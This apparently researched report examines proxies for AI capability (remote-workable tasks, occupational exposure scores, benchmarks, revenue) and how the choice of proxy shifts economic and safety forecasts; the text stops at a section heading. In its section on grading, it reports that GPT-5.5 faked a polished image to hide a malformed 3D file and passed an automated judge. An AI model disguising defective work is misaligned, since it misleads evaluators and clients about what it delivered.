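# Proxies for what AI can do, and how the choice of proxy shifts safety forecasts

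## What a proxy for AI capability has to stand in for

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually depend on an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Economists need that estimate to project wages and employment, and developers and governments need it to decide when safety measures must be ready. It is an estimate of capability reach, the set of tasks AI systems can do at a given date, whether or not anyone uses them for those tasks. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text and code, or agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of actions on a computer.

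Nobody can directly measure what AI can do, so forecasters rely on proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead. Four are in common use: the tasks a person could do remotely, scores that rate how far AI could speed up each occupation, the length of the tasks that models can finish, and the revenue of AI companies. Any errors in the proxy a forecaster picks carry over into the forecast.

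### Why nobody can observe capability reach

The number of tasks is the first obstacle. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 US occupations. Language models judged each pair from written descriptions and published evidence, which takes far less work than trying the tasks out. If an expert spent one hour grading a real attempt at each, a single pass would take more than nine years of full-time work. The list comes from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, which its staff compile largely from people who hold the jobs and from occupational experts. One of the tasks is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies."

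Even a complete pass through the database would leave gaps, because it describes lawful paid work. Building a biological weapon is nobody's listed occupation.

Researchers also have no fixed object to test. In *Position*, a paper on predicting AI's effects on labor, Lee (2026) contrasts AI with industrial robots, which do fairly specific jobs and which researchers can count and sort by function. The same AI model may write code for one worker and answer customers for another. Its performance also depends on the tools and software around it, so changes to these can expand what AI can do without a new model.

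New models appear quickly. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 twelve days later, and that model had a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, by September. The newest model is not always the strongest. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so anyone who tested only that release would have underestimated the capabilities that already existed.

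Some of the strongest models have few users or none outside the company that built them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its large increase in capabilities. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. These safeguards restrict who can use an ability, but the ability stays within capability reach as defined here.

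By August, Anthropic's staff were heavily using another model, known only as "Model 2", for coding and other work, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also reported less confidence in its own risk assessment than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. This is called saturation, when models score so high on a test that it stops measuring their limit. Access to the model is therefore not enough to determine what it can do.

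### From ability to use to payment

Most visible effects of a model's ability to do a task come only after people use it for that task and, in some cases, someone pays for that use. The spread of use across people, firms and tasks is called diffusion, or adoption. Lee treats capability and realized use as separate targets for prediction, since use also depends on cost, management, regulation and whether workers accept the tool.

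The gap between what AI could do and what people use it for can be large. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in a paper for Anthropic, compared the two for computer and mathematical occupations. Based on ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023, a language model, with extra software where necessary, could at least double the speed of work on 94% of the tasks. Observed work use of Anthropic's Claude models covered 33%. The figures are not fully comparable. The 94% is a judgment about speed from when models were much weaker. The 33% leaves out other companies' products and gives half weight to uses in which a person works alongside the model, so the figure for all AI products together is probably higher.

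Still, some of the gap is real. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated drug refills as a task a language model could speed up. Massenkoff and McCrory thought the rating seemed correct, but they had never observed Claude doing the task. Legal constraints, software requirements and human checks can all limit the use of an ability that already exists.

The delay varies by field. Coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Health-care systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, clinical integration and physician training. Adoption also varies between and within firms. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines use of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, found that the earliest adopters among US public companies were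 larger and more highly valued than average, and that workers with the same system differed widely in how much they used it. Adoption data therefore reflect much about the adopters, which makes them a weaker measure of what the model can do.

OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. The company reported that a typical power user drew on seven times as much computing power as a typical user.

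Payment is an even looser proxy. In January 2026 OpenAI counted more than 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT and found that people paying for the same plan differed widely in how deeply they used it, so the price of a subscription was a poor guide to how much the subscriber did with it. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), estimated that 90% or more of users paid nothing, which would leave roughly 80 million paying.

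### Where the four proxies sit

The four proxies attach to this chain at different points.

| Proxy | Step on the chain | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-workable tasks | Ability | A judgment about which tasks a person could do entirely through a computer, away from the workplace |
| Exposure scores | Ability | A rating of how much of a task or occupation AI could speed up, usually built on O*NET |
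| Time horizons | Ability | Actual attempts by models at a sample of tasks |
| Revenue | Payment | Companies' sales, often scaled up to a full year |

Remote-workable tasks and exposure scores are guesses at the first step, which a rater can make without running a model on the task. The occupational database does not yet help much in deciding which tasks can be done remotely. Its managers announced in September 2026, on their *What's New?* page, that a future release would include remote work among its measures of working conditions.

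A time horizon is based on actual tests of models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. The best-known series comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. None of the four proxies measures the middle step, use. To measure use, researchers need surveys or usage records, which cover only the people surveyed or the products logged.

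Time horizons are a type of benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on the same work. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a reported problem in a real software project and checks whether the model's code changes pass the project's tests.

Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to optimize for, so a model can do well without having the wider ability. It also notes that a capable agent can fail for some incidental reason and score low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and the real tasks on which they are reliable. Because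 the errors run both ways, a forecaster cannot correct them with a standard discount. A benchmark may also rank models correctly and still give a poor idea of how fast they are improving, because going from 40% to 60% need not be the same gain in ability as going from 60% to 80%.

### What the forecasts are aiming at

Safety forecasts are mostly about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that would let AI, or a person using it, cause severe harm. A capability threshold is the level of such an ability at which a developer or government says it will act. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

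Developers still need a way to test whether a model has passed a threshold written in words, and for this they use proxies of their own. In the same policy, Anthropic states that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a threshold has been passed. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it evaluates only AI research. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic uses AI research as an "early proxy" for automated research in general. This is reasonable if AI research is the first field that AI can automate, but if another field comes first, a reassuring result on AI research would be weak evidence that the threshold has not been passed.

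The wording of the thresholds also changes. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" in its AI research threshold refers to AI capabilities, after readers pointed out that it could also mean researchers' productivity. The two readings could easily give different dates, since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress in capabilities. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A forecast of when a model will cross a threshold should therefore specify which version of the threshold it uses.

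### Broad adoption and a single capable user

Economic effects need wide adoption. If AI can do a task in every hospital but only ten hospitals use it, national productivity barely moves. A severe harm, however, may need only one capable user with access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause severe harm, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that once many people hold powerful tools, one person might be enough to cause devastation.

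Both are claims about what could happen, and ability alone does not produce a catastrophe. An attacker may also need materials, money and time, and has to get past defenders who may be using the same models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats the risk as depending on whether AI helps the attacker substantially more than the defender. Some harms, such as mass unemployment, could only come through wide adoption.

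The number of people with access affects the odds of misuse. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt mass harm given the means. A system open to 100 vetted users would almost certainly include no such person, while one open to 800 million would include about 80. But access is different from diffusion. Adoption figures leave out people who have an account but have never found a use for it at work, and they would also leave out a thief who copied the model, though any of these people could misuse it.

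A case from 2026 shows how far an AI model's abilities can exceed what its adoption suggests. Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them) while Anthropic was offering it only to participants in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work. Surveys of AI adoption would have shown almost no sign of this ability.

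The second case involved a model still in development, with no sales or outside adoption. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that the model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI had not established that Astra could do this, but it tightened security and paused some internal work.

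Automated AI research needs even less diffusion, because the developer is itself the user.

### Four questions to ask of a proxy

A proxy can go wrong in several ways, and it helps to check them separately:

- Coverage: does the proxy include the tasks that matter for the forecast?
- Level: does it put today's capability at the right height?
- Rate: does it grow at the same speed as the capability?
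- Lag: does it move before the capability, or after it?

What a proxy has to stand in for depends on the purpose of the forecast. A proxy can predict adoption well and danger poorly, or vice versa. Revenue closely follows paid use because paid use generates it, but it would have given no sign of Astra in August 2026. A set of hacking exercises might give early warning of a cyberattack capability without helping to predict how many accountants will use AI next year.

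Confusing the two tests can also lead researchers to correct a proxy in the wrong direction. Mouchel and colleagues found that giving the rating model published evidence brought its exposure scores closer to observed use of Claude. They treat this as a sign that the scores became more realistic, which is true for predicting adoption, but they also caution that observed use depends on adoption and cannot replace a measure of capability. A score can move closer to observed use by dropping tasks that AI cannot do, which is an improvement for any purpose, or by dropping tasks like the drug refills, which AI could speed up but nobody has yet given it. Agreement with usage data does not distinguish between these changes, and the second makes the proxy worse for forecasting danger.

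## Remote-workable tasks as a boundary for AI

In 2020, economists sorted US jobs by whether people could do them remotely, to find out who could keep working through the COVID-19 pandemic. AI forecasters later borrowed the idea. An AI system without a robot body can exchange the same files and messages as a person working from home, so remote-workable tasks are a natural guess at the upper limit of what such a system could take over.

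### How jobs and tasks are classed as remote

The best-known classification comes from the 2020 paper *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* by the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman. O*NET's surveys of working conditions had no direct question about remote work, so they used the answers to rule out occupations that could not be done at home. They excluded an occupation if it met any one of several criteria, for example if the average respondent used email less than once a month or dealt with violent people at least once a week, or if most respondents worked outdoors every day. They classified every other occupation as one that could be done at home.

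According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, Dingel and Neiman concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages. Epoch's author wanted to know how much of the economy AI could automate without robots. Whole occupations are too coarse for this, since AI usually takes over some of a job's tasks before the rest, so the author had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in O*NET as remote or not.

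About 34% of tasks were labeled remote. This result disagrees with the 37% figure, despite the similar numbers, because only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. Epoch AI suggests that the pandemic lowered the standard for what counts as doing a job from home. Doctors saw patients by video, for example, which kept clinics going but may have meant worse care. The boundary therefore depends on how much loss of quality is acceptable to whoever draws it. The 34% also relies on one model's labels, and the author checked only a small random sample of them by hand. It is a share of tasks, which may differ from those tasks' share of hours or output.

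### Why forecasters use it as a finish line

The economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne stated the underlying assumption in 2024: "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated" (quoted in Schubert, 2025, *Organizational Technology Ladders*). Forecasters often go further and ask when AI will be able to do all remote work. The researcher Ege Erdil, for instance, used AI companies' revenue to estimate a date. This milestone is useful because it doesn't depend on any one benchmark and doesn't require forecasters to predict progress in robotics, which has been slower.

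Using remote-workable tasks as a boundary assumes, among other things, that physical tasks stay with people. This could fail if robots improve faster than expected. Even without robots, an AI system can contribute to a task outside the boundary by directing a person who does the physical part.

AI may still be unable to take over some remote-workable tasks because they require trust or legal permission. The classification records whether a person could do the task from home, and that person has a license and a reputation and can be held responsible. Forecasts of what AI is capable of can leave out legal permission, though employment forecasts must include it. Trust is harder to leave out, since winning it is part of the work in some jobs. The economist Nick Bloom, whom Schubert also quotes, advised workers to find roles that need some contact in person, even if only every other month.

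### How much output could remote labor add?

Epoch AI used the boundary to estimate what would happen to the economy if AI automated all remote work. The calculation uses a standard production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote labor, N is non-remote labor and A is the general level of technology. If R and N both start at 1, α is the initial share of output from remote tasks. The parameter ρ sets how easily one kind of labor can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is low, more of one kind of labor does little to make up for a lack of the other, just as taking more bookings does little for a restaurant that is short of cooks.

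Take σ = 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and let one third of output come from remote tasks. With A set to 1, the formula becomes:

Y = 1 / (1/(3R) + 2/3)

Output starts at 1. Ten times as much remote labor raises it to 1.43, and a hundred times as much to 1.49. As R grows without limit, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and output approaches 1/(2/3), or 1.5. At that point, only the fixed amount of non-remote labor limits output.

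For any σ below 1 the limit is (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)), and it rises steeply as σ approaches 1:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 38 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = R^(1/3) × N^(2/3), so a thousandfold increase in remote labor raises output tenfold, and further increases keep raising it. When σ is above 1, remote labor replaces non-remote labor more easily, so output grows even faster.

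The limit also depends on the remote share. At σ = 0.5, raising that share from one third to the 46% of wages that Dingel and Neiman found raises the limit from 1.5 to 1.85. Epoch AI treats 0.5 as a pessimistic case, taking the value from estimates of how well other goods substitute for food. It still projects that US output would double, because it assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move into non-remote jobs. In the example above, that would increase non-remote labor by a quarter and raise the limit from 1.5 to about 1.9.

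Epoch's author thinks an elasticity well above 1 is more likely, and expects output to grow tenfold or more. The main evidence is that US output fell only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although roughly a third of workers had moved to remote work. This is weak support for replacing physical tasks with remote ones, because most of those workers kept doing the same tasks from a different place. It mainly shows that many tasks could already be done remotely. The author acknowledges this reading, but argues that it also implies large gains, because the remote share of tasks would then be higher. That is true, but those gains would still have a limit, even if a higher one.

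The author also relies on a review of 682 estimates of how well skilled labor substitutes for unskilled labor. Most fell between 1 and 3, and the corrected estimate, after accounting for publication bias, was about 4. But skilled labor is not the same as remote labor, since some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to be on site.

### Why a limit on output does not limit harm

A low elasticity would limit AI's effect on the economy, but it gives no reassurance about cyberattacks. Even unlimited AI labor would change the economy only modestly, because the economy also needs people to build, cook and nurse. A cyberattack can run entirely through computers, so a shortage of those workers wouldn't slow it. If σ were close to zero, unlimited remote labor would add almost nothing to output, but an attacker could still have an unlimited supply of hackers.

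Some harms have a physical step, such as laboratory work for biological weapons. Even there, the elasticity for the whole economy is the wrong number to use, because an economy needs millions of people for its physical work and a single attack may need only a few.

### Testing AI on real remote projects

The classification measures how much work can be done remotely, but not how much of that work AI can do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this with real freelance work. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects. After adding some work from elsewhere and removing unsuitable projects, they had 240, covering fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and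 a professional's finished work. The projects took people more than 6,000 hours in total, with a median time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether it passes. The agent passes only if its work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects passed. An agent that does nine tenths of a project well gets no credit, even though its work might help a freelancer.

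In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. These were mostly cheap projects, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 36%. One common failure was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best score was more than six times as high. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.25%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher top score that month, 16.1%.

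Better equipment probably accounts for some of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a separate critic agent that sends poor work back for revision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The organization also let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, against $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. But better equipment cannot explain all of the rise, because Opus 4.8 had the same tools as Fable 5 and scored about half as much.

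### Why GDPval gave a more favorable picture

OpenAI researchers published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) in the same month that the Remote Labor Index appeared, with a very different result. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the test's tasks based on their own work, across 44 occupations. *GDPval* found the best models "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. It also starts from a version of the remote boundary, since it includes only occupations with a substantial amount of digital work.

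| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 1,320 tasks written by experts, mostly research and writing |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Grading | Human judges compare AI and human work | Human judges compare AI and human work |
| Best score, October 2025 | 2.5% | 47% |
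| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The evidence suggests that the difference in length is not the explanation. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models passed long projects at least as often as short ones. The models failed at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

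Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on AI economics, attributed the gap to context, arguing that GDPval describes its tasks in detail while freelance briefs leave much out. This may be partly right, but Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and Brand and Burnham judged the two tests similarly self-contained. Neither test lets the agent ask questions or get feedback from a client.

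The grading method can change scores substantially. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom whose 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. However, both headline scores come from human judges, and both count a tie with the professional as a success. GDPval's judges are asked to choose the work they prefer, while the Index's judges are asked whether a client would accept it. That difference could explain part of the 18-to-1 gap, but hardly all of it.

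The remaining explanation, the choice of tasks, is probably the main cause. The Index includes only work that evaluators can inspect in a web viewer, so it leans toward multimedia and leaves out back-end software development, a field where AI is strong. GDPval leans toward documents and spreadsheets. Results from a third test, APEX-Agents, support this explanation, because models improved quickly on tasks with mostly text output even though the file systems were cluttered with irrelevant material. The test consists of office tasks from banking, consulting and law. Its top score was 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* later listed 75.5%, on what may be a revised set of tasks.

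None of these scores measures the share of remote work that AI can do. The Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with a client or a team. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored almost perfectly, people would delegate tasks to it, as programmers already do, rather than automate whole jobs.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, their colleagues Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on something closer to a job. The models did work that the organization's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and were held to the standards for human staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% of the marks. In a later round, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

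### Does remote work predict the use of AI?

Across broad sectors, the prevalence of remote work moderately predicts generative AI adoption. Schubert compared each sector's share of US job postings that were fully remote with its share that mentioned generative AI. With both shares in logarithms, the remote share explained 43% of the variation in the generative AI share. Postings are an imperfect measure of adoption, since a firm can use AI heavily without mentioning it in its job ads.

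The correlation also exists partly because firms with better computer systems adopt new software first, which has little to do with what AI can do. Schubert studied firms that came under outside pressure to offer remote work, for example because they hired in places with long commutes. A remote share ten percentage points higher led these firms to raise their hiring for generative AI skills by at least 0.6 points, even after controlling for how well their work suited remote working and AI. Schubert's explanation is that firms that went remote invested in data systems and technical staff, which later made AI easier to adopt.

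Remote-workability may also add little to exposure scores. In *Remote Work and AI*, Gallacher (2024) compared Dingel and Neiman's classification with one such score. Exposure explained 75% of the variation in remote-workability across 22 major occupation groups, 72% across industries and 81% across cities. Averaging over large groups tends to strengthen correlations like these, and the paper is a preliminary draft. Both measures also draw on O*NET, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A forecaster who cites both as independent support is largely counting the same information twice. In Gallacher's data, each measure explained about 1% or less of the differences in job growth between occupations from 2022 to 2023.

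The boundary cannot predict how AI will affect different remote tasks, because they all fall on the same side of it. On Upwork, where almost all tasks are remote, it could not have predicted which freelancers would lose work and which would gain it. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of more than two million Upwork contracts, in which demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

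### An outer boundary, but a poor clock

The remote-workable share gives a rough upper limit on what AI could do alone, without robots or people acting on its instructions. It is useful if the forecaster states the conditions. The limit is loose, and estimates of the share differ by a factor of nearly three, depending on whether one counts jobs that people could do from home in an emergency or only jobs whose main tasks are all remote.

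The remote-work boundary doesn't show when AI will be able to do the tasks inside it, so forecasters who want a date have to add a trend from somewhere else, and the date depends on the trend they choose. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months. Those two scores fit both exponential growth, which would reach 100% around April 2027, and linear growth, which would reach it around April 2031. Neither is a serious forecast, given the change in equipment and the work that the Index leaves out.

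There is little reason to expect AI to become able to do all remote tasks at the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. All of these tasks were text-based, so the study could not detect AI's lag in visual and audio work. Difficulty varies in other ways too. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, built a test from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and biology, on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026. They consider it a mistake to choose tasks by share of output or from O*NET when the aim is to track the strongest models.

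A harmful ability can arrive long before AI can do every remote task, which matters for safety forecasts that use remote work as a boundary. In July 2026, the best model on the Remote Labor Index failed about 84% of its projects. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra's hacking abilities the following month. Anyone who had planned to have cyber defenses ready by the time AI could do all remote work would have been late.

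## How occupational exposure scores are made

Exposure scores are meant to measure how much AI could help with a task, which we can't tell just from knowing that a person could do it from home. Raters, who may be people or language models, read a one-line description of each task and judge whether AI could speed it up. Researchers then average the ratings to score whole occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work. Sixteen used O*NET, so most of these measures share its task list and gaps.

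### The question put to raters

The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study led by OpenAI researchers. It covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether access to a language model, alone or with software built on it, could at least halve the time a person needs to do the task at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped.

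Raters had to picture a specific worker and a specific model. The worker has average expertise in the job and a laptop, but no physical tools. The model is OpenAI's most powerful at the time, can take in only 2,000 words, and knows nothing from the past year unless the worker supplies it. Each task then goes into one of four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
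| E0 | The model cannot halve the time | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2 | The model alone cannot, but software built on it could | Prescribing antihistamines and other medication |
| E3 | The model could if it also had a system for viewing and creating images | Reading text from PDFs |

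The researchers merged E3 into E2 for their analyses. A task counted as E2 if a rater found the necessary software "easy to imagine", even if nobody had built it.

Eloundou and colleagues called the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they expected real time savings to fall short of the raters' guesses. A British adaptation, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), uses 25% instead, which can only increase the number of exposed tasks.

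People and GPT-4 each rated the tasks. The human raters were the researchers themselves and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the models well but not most of the occupations. On whether the model alone could halve the time a task takes, the two sets of ratings matched for 81% of tasks. They would have matched for about 75% by chance, because each set put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and the correlation between them was just 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.65 when E2 tasks also counted as exposed. People and GPT-4 therefore agreed much more on which tasks AI might eventually help with than on which ones it could already help with.

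### Three scores from one set of ratings

Each occupation gets three scores, which differ in how much credit they give E2 tasks. Alpha (α) gives none, beta (β) gives half and zeta (ζ) gives full credit. Later papers use other names for the broadest score, so the credit given to E2 tasks identifies a score more reliably than its letter does.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks. Four are E0, two are E1 and four are E2.

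- α = 2/10 = 0.2
- β = (2 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.4
- ζ = (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6

The choice matters as much across the whole economy. By the human ratings, about 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only E1 counts, and up to 49% do if E2 gets full credit. The study's best-known result, that 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, uses β.

Task weights also affect the score, though less. Eloundou and colleagues usually gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If the two E1 tasks above were supplemental and the other eight were core, β would fall from 0.40 to 0.33. When the researchers ignored the importance of tasks, barbers scored as fairly exposed, probably because a barber's few desk tasks counted as much as cutting hair.

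These scores reflect how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up, not how much of the work it could take over. If the ten tasks take equal time and AI halves the time needed for the six exposed ones, the worker saves 30% of the day, even though ζ is 0.6. A task that AI makes twice as fast and a task that AI does entirely by itself both count as 1. The scores therefore don't show progress from helping a worker to replacing one, which is often the progress that matters for forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

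### Abilities, patents and suitability for machine learning

The computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues started from the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. Crowd workers judged which of O*NET's 52 abilities relate to each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and language modeling. According to Putka and colleagues, an occupation's score combines these links, weighted by how important and how common each ability is in the job. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that the scores cover 774 occupations and are scaled to average zero. They can rank accountants against roofers, but they don't measure what share of the work AI could speed up, and their average would still be zero if AI became twice as capable.

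The economist Michael Webb used software to extract verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from the titles of AI patents and look for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores higher if its pairs appear often in the patents. This replaces a rater's opinion with a record of what inventors were working on. But an inventor can patent a method that works poorly, and a general-purpose chatbot can be used for a task that no patent title mentions.

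Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the "suitability for machine learning" of 2,069 work activities by having people rate each one from 1 to 5 on 23 criteria. The researchers wanted to find out whether a system could learn to turn an activity's inputs into the right outputs. The resulting scores vary little between occupations, ranging from 2.60 to 3.55 across the 750 that Eloundou and colleagues used for comparison.

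*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and receives a reward for success. Its index rates how easily developers could build a practice environment for each task, including how easily they could check the results. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high on this index but low on general exposure, while chief executives and microbiologists show the reverse. An index of what AI could learn might give earlier warning than a rating of what it can do now, but it does not show whether any developer has done the training.

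### Measures built from chat logs

Other researchers have used records of what people ask AI to do. Handa and colleagues matched millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and calculated what fraction of each occupation's tasks appeared. Tomlinson and colleagues did something similar with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They separated what the user wanted from what the AI did, and adjusted for how often the AI succeeded and how much of the activity it covered.

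Massenkoff and McCrory's "observed exposure", developed at Anthropic, combines usage logs with ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) sets out the formula. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in the sample of work-related Claude use and has a 2023 β of at least 0.5. A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far people hand it over to Claude. The occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each task takes.

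The second test makes a measure of current use depend on a judgment from 2023. About 44% of tasks fail the test and would score zero no matter how much people used Claude for them. Few such cases have appeared so far, since only 3% of the tasks Anthropic had observed were rated as unexposed. But tasks that AI learned to do after 2023 would probably be in that 3%, and a forecaster would most want to see those. The test also prevents observed exposure from serving as an independent check on the 2023 scores.

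Logs reflect who uses a platform as well as what AI is good at. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) estimated how employment changed in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. Switching to another platform's logs, with everything else the same, changed the estimate by a factor of 1.9. Logs from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave estimates with opposite signs.

### Different raters, different scores

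Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested whether the 2023 method gives stable results when the rater changes. They gave the same instructions and tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Mean exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and agreement on individual labels was as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model rated 3% of occupations as highly exposed and another 51%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reported that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

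Progress in AI doesn't explain the spread well. All three models are newer than GPT-4, yet GPT-4's mean in 2023, 34% by the β score, falls between their highest and lowest means. The instructions also describe a model that can take in only 2,000 words, so even a more advanced rater that followed them literally would still be judging the AI of 2023.

The disagreement affects research that uses the scores. When Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on county-level employment, they found a significant negative effect using one rater's scores and an insignificant positive effect using another's.

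Some instructions produce more consistent scores. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models apply their reinforcement learning index, the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97. Some of that agreement is easy to get, because 44% of tasks score zero for requiring a body, and models rarely disagree about which tasks are physical. Even so, correlations for individual tasks were between 0.87 and 0.90. Detailed instructions probably improve consistency, but agreement between models doesn't show that their scores are correct.

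### How much credit should unbuilt software get?

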